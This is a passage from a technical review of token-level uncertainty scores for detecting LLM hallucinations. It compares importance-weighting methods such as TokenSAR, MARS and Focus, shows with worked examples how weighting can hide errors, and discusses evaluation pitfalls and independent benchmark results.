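where Hₜ is token entropy, not the surprisal that TokenSAR uses. The encoder reads the question too, but only the answer's tokens get weights. Because the encoder and the language model split text into tokens differently, the method also has to match up the two sets of tokens.

Suppose a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", which has six tokens. Let "Paris" have a vector of length 6 and the other tokens 0.8 each, so the weights are 0.60 for "Paris" and 0.08 for each of the others. If the token entropy is 1.5 for "The", 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.1 for the rest, the plain average is 0.35 and the weighted score is 0.27. If we swap the entropies of "The" and "Paris", so that the model is unsure about "Paris" and confident about "The", the average is still 0.35 but the weighted score rises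 to 0.95.

The idea behind this is that training should lengthen the vectors of words that separate right answers from wrong ones, but the loss doesn't require that. It depends on the direction of the averaged vector, and a token could have a long vector that points the same way in every answer and so doesn't help separate them. Each token's vector also contains information about the words around it, so the longest vector could be that of a word near the key one.

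To check which tokens get the most weight, the researchers used answers that Mistral-7B gave to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They kept the 232 answers that were correct and contained exactly one accepted form of the reference answer. The highest-weighted token was part of that form in 167 of the 232 answers (72%). A randomly chosen token would be part of it 3.9% of the time.

That is a strong result, but random choice is a weak baseline, and the test doesn't show how often the untrained encoder or a deletion method would find the same words.

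A bigger limitation is that every answer in the test was correct. The weights are supposed to help detect wrong answers, so they have to emphasize the word that makes an answer wrong. This could be harder than emphasizing the key word in a correct answer. The encoder was trained to group correct answers together but never to group wrong answers that agree, so it could have learned something specific to correct answers. The mistake might also be in a clause that doesn't look like the answer. The test finds the important words by searching for the reference answer, which a wrong answer usually doesn't contain, so testing wrong answers would require someone to mark the mistakes by hand.

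A little evidence suggests that the encoder also works on wrong answers. It gave two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two sentences naming Paris. But this is only one pair of whole answers, and it doesn't show which words received the weight.

### Do the new weights catch more errors?

Hoche and colleagues tested the weights on six models and six datasets. Three of the models answered text questions and the other three answered questions about images, which makes 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over three models:

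| Dataset | Type | Plain token entropy | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Text | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| WebQuestions | Text | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| HotpotQA | Text | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| ADVQA | Images | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| OKVQA | Images | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| VizWiz | Images | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| All 18 combinations | | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The weighting improved 15 of the 18 combinations. The overall gain was similar when the researchers labelled each question by majority vote over the 20 sampled answers instead of by a single answer. The weighting adds only about a hundredth of a second per question.

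All three failures were on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one source. The AUROC fell from 0.785 to 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.704 to 0.688 for Phi-3.5-mini and from 0.725 to 0.679 for Mistral-7B. The drop is clearly larger than the margins of error only for Mistral-7B, but a fall in all three models is hard to dismiss. These results also contradict the paper's claim that the weights strictly improve token-level methods.

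The plain average worked best on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, it even beat every method that compares 20 answers, so the tokens that lost weight must have carried useful information about errors. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that when a model answers a question in several steps, its uncertainty can appear at an intermediate step, while the encoder, trained mostly on questions with a single short answer, puts the weight on the final name.

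The retrained encoder helps more when it compares whole answers. Replacing the entailment model in semantic entropy with this encoder raised the average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726, and the best method that used the encoder reached 0.759. The encoder improved 120 of 126 results across all seven methods tested, including token entropy. Three of the six exceptions are the HotpotQA results for token entropy. However, weighted token entropy needs only one answer, and its average of 0.678 is close to the 0.682 of the best method that uses a standard entailment model to compare 20 answers.

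The experiments don't include TokenSAR, MARS or any other method that deletes part of the answer. The gain could come from a better encoder, and using that encoder with token deletion might work at least as well as measuring the lengths of the tokens' vectors.

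## When does the weighting hide a real error?

Importance weights can hide an error when the only sign of doubt about it falls on a token that matters little to the meaning, because the weights reduce that token's effect on the uncertainty score.

The formula for the difference between a weighted score and the plain average shows when this happens. It is easier to read after subtracting s̄, the answer's average surprisal, from each token's surprisal sᵢ:

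weighted score − length-normalised score = Σ (wᵢ − 1/n) × (sᵢ − s̄)

The subtraction doesn't change the total, because the weights and the equal shares both add up to 1. A token pulls the weighted score below the plain average if it is more surprising than average and has less than an equal share of the weight, or if it is less surprising than average and has more than an equal share.

The formula doesn't account for whether a token is correct. Two tokens with the same surprisal and weight affect the uncertainty score equally, even if the model was choosing between two prepositions at one and between a right and a wrong date at the other. Lowering the weight removes noise in the first case, but in the second it removes evidence of a possible factual error.

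Nobody seems to have catalogued the ways weighting can hide evidence of an error. The arithmetic and some scattered examples suggest three: a decisive word gets too little weight, the mistake is in a minor detail, or the uncertainty appears before the word it concerns.

### A decisive word with a low weight

Suppose someone asks a model whether a tomato is botanically a fruit. After "A tomato is", the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.4. It samples "not" and answers "A tomato is not a fruit", although the correct answer was more likely. If the other five tokens each have a probability of 0.97, the plain average of the negative log-probabilities is 0.178. With a weight of only 0.02 on "not", the weighted score is 0.048, close to the 0.030 the answer would get if "not" also had a probability of 0.97.

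These numbers are invented, and a weight that low requires a similarity model whose score hardly changes when "not" is deleted. The sentence about research grants suggests that this can happen, because deleting "not" from it may have changed the similarity by only 0.02.

A single digit can also determine whether an answer is correct. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a multiple-choice physics question on which GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then gave the result as 9.8 m/s². At the first digit of the result, "9" had a probability of 0.54 and "8" had 0.29, so the uncertainty was visible where the error began. Nobody ran a deletion method on this answer, but removing the "9" would leave ".8 m/s²", and general sentence encoders are often poor with numbers, so the method might give that digit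 too little weight.

SAR can also give names little weight. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography that mentions Santa Cruz twice. SAR's token weights made the second mention look fairly certain, because removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" left the sentence very similar to the original.

Some methods choose important words by type instead of by deletion. One of them, Focus, gives every token a weight of zero except keywords such as names. *HD-NDEs* (2025) tested Focus on true statements and on false versions that GPT-4o made with minimal changes, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Focus had an average AUROC of 0.58 across six models and four subjects. On two sets of ordinary questions and answers, it scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

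The keyword filter doesn't seem to explain the drop, since an unweighted average of token probabilities did no better on the altered statements (0.56). For the ordinary questions, the researchers had also picked right and wrong answers whose wording differed as much as possible, which probably made them easier to tell apart. The models were reading statements they hadn't written, so the test is weak evidence of how uncertain they are when writing.

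### A wrong detail in a right answer

A model asked who discovered penicillin might answer "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929." The name is right, but the year should be 1928. A method that weights tokens by how well they answer the question should put most of the weight on "Alexander Fleming", so even high uncertainty about the year might not raise the overall uncertainty score much.

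In the Burj Khalifa answer, Bakman and colleagues list an importance of only 0.0083 for "Dubai". Suppose a model named the wrong city, with a probability of 0.05 for the city's first token, and the weights stayed the same. That token would add 0.046 to the MARS score of the 38-token answer, compared with 0.079 under equal weights. The building's name has about half the total weight, so the model's confidence in it would keep the score low.

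Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the reader wants. The error doesn't matter to someone who only needs the discoverer's name, but someone who copies the whole sentence into an essay will repeat it.

Standard tests are bad at finding this problem. They usually give the whole answer one label, and a judge model with "Alexander Fleming" as its reference might well mark the penicillin answer correct. Ignoring the doubtful year would then raise the AUROC, because an answer labelled correct would get a lower uncertainty score. Some of the gains reported for importance weighting could therefore come from hiding real errors that don't affect the labels. This follows from how the tests work, and no experiment shows how large the effect is.

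One remedy is to split the answer into claims and score each one, as CCP does. The year and the name would then get separate scores.

### Doubt that appears before the word it concerns

Suppose a model completes "The largest land animal is" with "an elephant". It gives "an" a probability of 0.5 and then "elephant" a probability of 0.95. Deletion might give "an" a weight of 0.05 and "elephant" 0.95. Counting only these two tokens, the weighted score is

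0.05 × 0.693 + 0.95 × 0.051 = 0.083

while the plain average is 0.372. The weighted score makes the model look sure of the animal. But if the other half of the probability was on "a", followed by "hippopotamus" or "giraffe", the model made part of its choice at the article. By the time it reached the noun, "an" had already ruled those animals out.

The full probability of "an elephant" is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If the article had a probability of 1 and the noun had a probability of 0.475, the model would be equally unsure of the phrase, and the plain average would still be 0.372. But the weighted score would be 0.707, more than eight times as high as before. Unequal weights make the score depend on which token is uncertain, even when the product of the probabilities is the same.

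The low score would be justified if the main alternative to "an" had been "the", as in "the elephant", because the uncertainty would then be only about wording. Surprisal can't distinguish this case from one where the uncertainty is about meaning.

There is direct evidence that models sometimes choose an article to fit a noun they haven't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". They found that internal features representing the coming noun were already active at "is". Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", making the features five times as strong made "an" more likely.

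The effect was much weaker when the right article was "a", which models tend to choose by default. It also varied with model size. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it should, while the two smallest models always predicted "a", so a small model's uncertainty at the article may reveal little about the noun. The researchers found a similar pattern with verbs. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is", the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are".

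A model's uncertainty can also appear much earlier than the word just before the error. Bigelow and colleagues took one answer to each question, swapped individual tokens for likely alternatives, and had GPT-3.5 finish the answer 30 times from each alternative. Sometimes the final result depended on a token that looks trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely result was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it wrote a different token there. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but dropped out partway through. Deleting that parenthesis from the finished text would hardly change the meaning.

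The researchers detected at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome in 27% of the answers from GSM8K, 43% from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and none from a simple coin-flip task. They analysed only 30 questions per task and one model, which is now old. Many of the changes happened at content words, which importance weights might well preserve. In one case the right answer was the actress Robin Tunney. The model's answer was uncertain until it wrote "Mia", after which the likely answer was Mia Sara.

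Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that token entropy signals a mistake mainly at its first token. They used answers by Llama 2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. Entropy separated the first token of such a passage from supported text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so weights that favour the most meaningful word in a passage could easily favour one that carries almost no signal. Snel and Oh don't report how many of the first tokens are articles or other filler, which we would need to know to estimate how much of the signal such weights would lose.

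This problem affects both deletion-based weights and weights from a retrained encoder. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes its method as reducing the weight of "structurally necessary tokens that carry no answer content". The "an" in "an elephant" fits that description, yet its probability can carry information about the answer. Uncertainty at earlier steps might also explain why the retrained encoder's weights made results worse on HotpotQA, though nobody has checked.

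### Errors that no weights can reveal

All three routes require the model to be uncertain about at least one token. If it is confident at every token of a wrong answer, the weighting can't hide or reveal the error, because a weighted average can't be higher than the largest surprisal in the answer. For example, if every token has a probability of at least 0.95, the score can't exceed about 0.051.

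Language models often make errors while showing little uncertainty. Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of wrongly answered questions had zero semantic entropy, meaning that all the sampled answers had the same meaning. They then measured token uncertainty on the zero-entropy questions, using a score that combines average token entropy with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. Between 21% and 56% of the wrong cases had lower uncertainty than the median correct case. A useless score would give about 50%, so token uncertainty helped a lot on some datasets and not at all on others.

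However, the model may not have been confident at every token in some of these errors. The score is averaged over the whole answer, so one very uncertain token could be hidden by many confident ones. Checking the largest surprisal in each answer would help identify these cases. If it is low, the model was confident throughout. If it is high but the weighted score is low, the weights have suppressed some uncertainty, which may or may not have been about a fact.

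### Keeping a minimum weight

The simplest safeguard is to stop any token's weight from falling to nearly zero. Take a ten-token answer with one token that has a probability of 0.05, and so a surprisal of 3.0, and an importance of 0.02. Its contribution to the score depends on the weighting:

| Weighting | Weight of the token | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 0.02 | 0.06 |
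| MARS formula | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Equal weights | 0.10 | 0.30 |

MARS triples the contribution because it spreads half its total weight equally over the tokens. A MARS score is therefore always exactly halfway between the plain average and the score from importance alone. For "an elephant", MARS gives 0.228, while importance alone gives 0.083. Half of what weighting by importance alone would have removed stays in the score, whether it is evidence or noise. If the doubtful token in the table were a harmless "of", it would add the same 0.18.

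The protection also shrinks as the answer gets longer. In a 100-token answer, the minimum weight is 0.005, so a token with a surprisal of 3.0 might add as little as 0.015. The plain average has the same weakness, since the token would add only 0.03 to it.

Bakman and colleagues didn't vary MARS's minimum weight when they tested its individual design choices. Their results therefore can't show whether half of the total weight is a good share to spread equally across tokens, or whether the minimum helps detect any errors that the weighting would otherwise hide.

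### Grouping words and carrying doubt forward

Deleting whole phrases helps with two of the problems. It stops "Santa" and "Cruz" from standing in for each other, although deleting the whole name could still have little effect if it also appears elsewhere in the sentence. It can also fix the elephant example. The tool that MARS uses to find phrases keeps an article with its noun, so "an" and "elephant" would share their weight equally, and the score would return to 0.372. But the tool puts verbs and prepositions in separate phrases, so grouping wouldn't help if the doubt about a number appeared at "is" or "are".

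Phrase grouping is the best-tested of these safeguards. Bakman and colleagues found that it gave a higher AUROC than token-level deletion, but they didn't check which errors it recovered.

Giving a phrase's whole weight to its most uncertain token, often the first, can also help. When MARS scores were averaged over several sampled answers, this raised AUROC from 0.759 to 0.771 on Llama2-7b and from 0.785 to 0.792 on Mistral-7b. It made almost no difference with semantic entropy.

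A more general remedy is to carry uncertainty about early tokens over to later ones. Kang and colleagues describe RAUQ, a method that combines each token's probability with a confidence value carried over from the previous token. How much carries over depends on how strongly selected attention heads link the two tokens. In the elephant example, some of the uncertainty about "an" would count towards the uncertainty about "elephant".

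Focus also passes doubt forward, but it would probably miss this case. In the formula that Yeh and colleagues give, any token that isn't a keyword scores zero, so it passes nothing on. A method has to carry the doubt forward before it discards the filler. Combining RAUQ's approach with importance weights from deletion seems untested.

### Reporting the largest surprisal

Another option is to show the weighted score next to the largest single surprisal in the answer. In the ten-token example, a user would see a low weighted score and the token with a surprisal of 3.0, and could judge whether that token matters.

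The largest surprisal has already been used as a score by itself. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares it with average surprisal for finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, and ChemAU uses an adjusted version of it for steps in chemistry problems. Showing it beside an importance-weighted score is only a proposal. No study seems to have measured how many more errors people would find with both scores, or how much time they would waste on harmless tokens.

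Flagging answers by their largest surprisal could cause many false alarms. Suppose 5% of harmless tokens have a surprisal of at least 3.0, independently of each other. The chance that an answer contains at least one such token is then 40% for ten tokens and over 99% for 100, so a fixed threshold of 3.0 would flag nearly every long answer. The largest surprisal can also miss moderate doubt. For "an elephant", it is only 0.69, which would be ordinary for a filler word.

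Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, take a related approach but train a small network to find the suspicious tokens. The network scores each token using the language model's internal vectors, and the method averages only the highest scores, three of them in a 20-token answer. Each training answer is labeled only as right or wrong. Training raises the top scores in wrong answers and lowers them in right ones, so the network learns to find suspicious tokens without token-level labels.

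This avoids deciding in advance that a "not" or an article is unimportant, and it keeps a long stretch of ordinary text from diluting a few suspicious tokens. Niu and colleagues report better results than MARS. But their method also uses the model's internal vectors, so the comparison doesn't show that its choice of tokens causes the improvement. The method also can't work with a commercial model that returns only text and probabilities.

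### Protecting negations and numbers

A developer could also keep a list of tokens, such as "not", "never", digits and units, that must never get less than an equal share of the weight. This would fix the tomato example, because giving "not" a weight of 1/6 and the other tokens the rest returns the score to 0.178. No study seems to have tested such a list together with deletion weights.

Some evidence supports including numbers. In the biographies by ChatGPT that Yeh and colleagues studied, 36.2% of numbers were part of an error, the highest share they list for any part of speech. The share was 33.6% for common nouns and 11.7% for prepositions and similar words.

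The same study shows the likely drawback of using a list of protected word types. Focus, whose filter works like such a list, missed few errors in names but raised many false alarms about them. In one biography it marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as doubtful, though both were correct. For verbs, auxiliaries and adverbs, it raised few false alarms but missed many errors. A list can ensure that a word's uncertainty counts without making that uncertainty a good guide to whether the word is correct.

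Some existing methods discount negations. CCP treats every word on a standard list of function words as certain. Many such lists include "not", and with one of those, CCP ignores any doubt about whether a sentence should be negative. Weighting words by rarity, which Kang and colleagues also describe, has a similar problem because "not" is very common.

### Has anyone measured the lost errors?

No one seems to have directly counted the errors that a plain average catches and importance weighting misses. Yeh and colleagues come closest. They labelled each name, date and other short unit of the ChatGPT biographies as right or wrong, and took the token probabilities from other models. About 15% of the units were wrong.

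With probabilities from Llama3-8B, plain surprisal caught 74% of the wrong units, while SAR's token weights caught 51%. SAR had the highest miss rate for most types of name, which the researchers attribute to its unreliable importance weights.

That apparently large loss is hard to interpret because each method used the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall, and those thresholds led to very different numbers of warnings. The reported precision implies that plain surprisal flagged about 62% of all units and SAR about 29%. Plain surprisal would catch more errors just by flagging twice as much text. SAR also had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.57, so across all thresholds its weights helped more than they hurt. It is unknown how many errors the weights would hide if both methods gave the same number of warnings.

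*DEEPO* (2026) provides part of a template for measuring this. The method trains models that describe images and video, giving some tokens more weight than others. Two annotators marked the tokens that contained errors, which made up 6.4% of the text in one dataset and 7.1% in another. Those tokens received about 10.7% and 12.1% of the weighted training signal. The same calculation for TokenSAR or MARS would show whether their weights favour the words that make an answer wrong. However, the rule that annotators must mark articles, connectives and other function words as correct would have to change, because it would exclude uncertainty that first appears at an article and possibly some small words that decide the meaning.

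A direct test would use wrong answers and the token probabilities of the model that wrote them. Annotators would mark every word that makes an answer wrong, including negations, units and minor details. Researchers could also look for uncertainty that appeared before those words. As Bigelow and colleagues did, they could continue the answer from likely alternatives at each token, then find the point where the error became likely. That method used about a million tokens per answer and cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5, so testing a few hundred answers would be affordable.

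The researchers would then set thresholds so that the plain average and the weighted score flag the same number of answers, and count the wrong answers that only one of them flags. For each error that only the plain average flags, they would use the marked tokens to check whether the uncertainty was on a decisive word, a minor detail or an earlier token. They would repeat the count with a minimum weight or a protected list to see how many errors each safeguard recovers and how many other errors are no longer flagged as a result.

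## Do the gains survive independent tests, and is perturbation worth its cost?

Most of the gains reported for importance weighting come from the researchers who invented the methods. Tests by others are less favourable, especially to TokenSAR, although weighting seems to help find the wrong parts of a long answer.

### TokenSAR against equal weights

The most direct comparison comes from a paper about a rival method. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, tested TokenSAR and perplexity on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the length-normalised score, so the two rank answers identically and have the same AUROC. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was right. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models, with the plain probability of the whole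 answer for comparison:

| Questions | Length-normalised | TokenSAR | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.721 | 0.701 | 0.753 |
| TriviaQA | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| WebQuestions | 0.689 | 0.663 | 0.718 |

TokenSAR did worse than equal weighting in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and tied in the other.

Yaldiz and colleagues had found the opposite on the same three question sets, with TokenSAR ahead by 0.014 to 0.050. Answer style might explain the disagreement. Yaldiz and colleagues used chat and instruction-tuned models, which tend to reply in full sentences, while Cao and colleagues gave their models example answers of a few words, such as "Lorne Balfe". A two-word name contains no filler to discount, but deletion can still weight its tokens unequally and may favour a later token that carries little of the uncertainty. Testing this explanation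 would require varying the answer style while keeping everything else the same.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets, using several judge models to label the answers. TokenSAR placed in the top three in 6.2% of the tests and perplexity in 12.5%. A score ranked at random would place in the top three about 21% of the time.

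Comparing whole answers worked much better. SentSAR reached the top three in 43.8% of the tests, but SAR, which adds token weights to it, did so in only 12.5%. SAR also removes SentSAR's penalty for length, as it did in the original experiments, so the weights may not account for the whole drop. Cao and colleagues found SAR slightly ahead of SentSAR, by 0.004 on Natural Questions and 0.006 on TriviaQA.

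*Addressing Pitfalls* comes from four of SDLG's developers, three of whom also developed another score in the comparison, the sum of surprisals for the model's most likely answer. That gives them some stake in the outcome. But SentSAR reached the top three more often than their own score did (37.5%), so it's hard to attribute TokenSAR's poor results to bias.

### MARS and the choice of threshold

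Neither of these papers tests MARS. The only comparisons of MARS against equal weighting seem to come from teams that include its developers. One is *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, which shares four of its seven authors with the MARS paper. It measures whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions still works on another, which AUROC does not capture.

Someone who wants to catch 80% of wrong answers has to choose a cut-off score using questions with known answers. The researchers did this for every target from 0 to 100%. They then applied each cut-off to new questions and measured how far the share of wrong answers caught was from the target. The table shows the average gap on TriviaQA, where 0.10 means missing the target by ten percentage points:

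| Model | Source of the cut-off | Length-normalised | MARS | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.077 |

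MARS had a smaller gap than equal weighting in three of the four cases where the cut-off came from different questions. It also did better for both models when the researchers applied a cut-off from TriviaQA to GSM8K (0.088 against 0.102 for Llama, and 0.049 against 0.069 for GPT-4o-mini). Of the other 18 scores, only semantic entropy and a measure of the distance between sampled answers were as consistent across question sets.

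This finding could matter more in practice than a gain of two or three AUROC points, because people rarely have labelled answers to the exact questions their users will ask. It would be more convincing if a team unconnected to MARS had found it.

Importance weights offer no obvious protection when a prompt makes the model overconfident. Telling the models to answer confidently and avoid hesitation made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and scores based on token probabilities declined most with GPT-4o-mini. Typing errors and earlier conversation did much less damage.

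### How labels and length change the ranking

The way researchers label answers can favour some scores over others. With Rouge-L and a one-word reference, for example, a cut-off of 0.5 marks any answer of three or more words as wrong, even if it contains the right word. A score that only counted words would therefore appear to detect mistakes well.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, answer length alone reached the top three in 31.2% of the tests with the judge models' labels. This rose to 56.2% when the researchers chose the labelling method that most favoured answer length. With the same kind of choice, perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. TokenSAR stayed at 6.2%, so an unlucky choice of labels doesn't explain its low score.

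Random labelling errors are less harmful than systematic ones. If each label has a probability p of being flipped, independently of the answer, the expected AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, scores of 0.80 and 0.78 become 0.740 and 0.724. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. Errors that fall mainly on long answers can change the order.

Even a judge model gives noisy results. The researchers estimate that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halves it, and going beyond about ten adds little benefit. Two scores tested on the same labels share part of this error, so the difference between their AUROCs is more reliable than either AUROC alone. Still, TokenSAR's original lead of 0.003 over the best simple baseline is tiny compared with this noise.

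Response length can also help predict errors. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, tested nine models on problems that require written reasoning. The probability of the whole response, which falls as the response gets longer, had an average AUROC of 0.667 on GSM8K and 0.790 on MATH, a set of harder problems. The average token probability scored 0.611 and 0.690. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong responses being longer, and it shrank when right and wrong responses had similar lengths.

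Importance weights that add up to 1 discard this information, just as dividing by length does. That may be one reason the plain answer probability beat TokenSAR on all three question sets in Cao and colleagues' tests.

The ranking also depends on how researchers combine results from many experiments. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), several of whom also developed CCP, average each method's rank across tests of question answering, summarisation and translation. *Addressing Pitfalls* uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and treats each combination of model and dataset as a match between two scores. Both approaches count a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1, so they show which method usually wins but not whether its advantage justifies any extra computation.

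### Finding mistakes in long answers

HalluEntity, a dataset from Yeh and colleagues, is the best available test of token weights in longer text. It contains 157 ChatGPT biographies with 18,785 labelled units. GPT-4o assigned the labels using existing true-or-false judgments about the facts in the text, and the researchers checked them. They compared five scores, using token probabilities from 17 open models.

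The table shows results averaged over the 17 models. The second column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.15 for random guessing because 15% of the units are wrong.

| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.567 | 0.167 |
| Token entropy | 0.572 | 0.183 |
| CCP | 0.561 | 0.236 |
| SAR's token weights | 0.674 | 0.260 |
| Focus | 0.775 | 0.375 |

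SAR's weights improved on plain surprisal for every model, by 0.086 to 0.135 AUROC. This gain is much larger and steadier than TokenSAR's on short answers.

But part of the gain probably comes from the labels. The annotation rules count neutral words such as "he", "in" and "on" as correct, so any method that lowers their scores will raise the AUROC, even if it is no better at telling a right date from a wrong one. Focus, which ignores everything except keywords, benefits even more. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for content words alone, which would show how much of the gain remains.

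SAR missed many errors but had the lowest rate of false alarms for most types of word. Words later in a sentence were more likely to be part of an error, with rates of 9% for the first six words, 25% for those in the middle and 36% for the last six. Models are less certain at the start of a sentence than later on, so plain surprisal raises many false alarms early and misses many errors later.

All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors. Where fewer than 10% of the units were wrong, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 0.2. For CCP in particular, the threshold with the best F1 score flagged every unit in the text for 16 of the 17 models.

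HalluEntity scores each unit separately, so the rest of the biography doesn't dilute the effect of a mistake. A single score for the whole text would be much less sensitive. The biographies average about 200 words. In one with 200 tokens, an equal share of the weight would be 0.005 per token. A wrong token with a surprisal of 3.0 and ten times that weight would add only 0.15 to the total, and ordinary variation in the other 199 tokens could easily hide that. Importance weights therefore seem more useful for deciding which parts of a long answer to check than for deciding whether to trust the whole answer.

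*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* describes a way to avoid scoring long answers directly. A language model splits the text into claims and writes a question for each one. The original model answers the question, and the uncertainty method scores this short answer. If the answer disagrees with the claim, the claim automatically gets a high uncertainty score. This worked better than scoring the claim as a reply to the original prompt, and averaging over five questions per claim improved the results further. But it requires generating a lot of extra text, so MARS loses its main advantage over methods that sample several answers.

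Performance still fell compared with short questions. Kang and colleagues, four of whom worked on both MARS and LARS, report these AUROCs for trivia and for claims in biographies:

| Score | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | Biographies, Llama-3-8B | Biographies, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
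| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.698 | 0.717 |

On the biographies, asking the model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 beat every more elaborate score in the table. The comparison has no equal-weight baseline, so it can't show whether MARS's weights helped.

### Alternatives to deleting tokens

Several methods try to solve the filler problem, or the related problem of uncertainty that appears early, without comparing altered copies of the answer.

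RAUQ uses the model's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In Kang and colleagues' description, the confidence in token i is

cᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁

where aᵢ is the attention from token i to the previous token in a selected attention head, and α sets how much doubt carries over. The score averages −log cᵢ over the answer and takes the highest value among several layers of the model. In the elephant example, "an" had a probability of 0.5 and "elephant" 0.95. With α = 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, the confidence in "elephant" is 0.675. If the model had been certain of "an", it would be 0.875. RAUQ would carry the doubt forward even if the alternative to "an" had been a harmless "the", however. Kang and colleagues' experiments don't include RAUQ, but Focus passes doubt forward in a similar way. In HalluEntity, Focus missed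 fewer errors towards the ends of sentences but raised more false alarms there.

Li and colleagues' method, UQAC, uses attention to find the steps that matter in a long chain of reasoning. It finds up to three earlier tokens that the final answer attends to most, then repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no more in the reasoning. From the resulting chain, it keeps up to ten tokens that most resemble the answer in the model's output scores. It then swaps in likely alternatives for these tokens, one at a time, and adds up the probabilities of reaching the same answer. This alters the text slightly but needs no separate similarity model.

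UQAC mainly improves calibration, meaning its confidence is closer to the actual rate of correct answers. On MATH, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 percentage points, compared with 42 for the average token probability. It was no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.695 against 0.690. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, it raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667. Sampling five answers and checking how often they agreed scored 0.795 on both sets but took much more computation. The experiments don't include SAR or MARS.

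LARS, the scorer trained on labelled answers, had the highest AUROC of any method in the table above on TriviaQA, but it lost most of its lead on biographies. Its thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. *Reconsidering* trained LARS on 18,000 labelled answers from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and GSM8K. With GPT-4o-mini, thresholds chosen on GSM8K missed their targets on TriviaQA by an average of 29 percentage points, and thresholds chosen on TriviaQA missed theirs on GSM8K by 40. LARS therefore best suits developers who have labelled answers to the kind of question their users will ask.

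Cao and colleagues' Semantic Token Clustering (STC) adds up the probabilities of words that mean the same thing. Beforehand, it sorts the tokens in the model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups by the vectors the model stores for them. One group contains "TV", "Television" and "televis". For each token the model writes, STC adds the probabilities of all tokens in the same group, plus any other token that matches the start of the text the model wrote from that point on. If "TV" has a probability of 0.5, "television" 0.3 and "radio" 0.2, the sum for "TV" is 0.8. The answer's uncertainty is one minus the product of the sums for all its tokens.

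Averaged over the six models, STC scored 0.794 on Natural Questions, 0.889 on TriviaQA and 0.745 on WebQuestions. These scores are 0.016 to 0.041 higher than those of the plain answer probability, and the first two are slightly higher than CCP's. STC's groups don't depend on context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with the wrong words. STC also can't ignore alternatives that change the subject. In the example of the treaty signed in 1648, it would treat "October" and "1658" as equal evidence of doubt, while CCP would ignore "October". STC still does as well as CCP, so such cases may be uncommon in short answers.

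### What the methods cost

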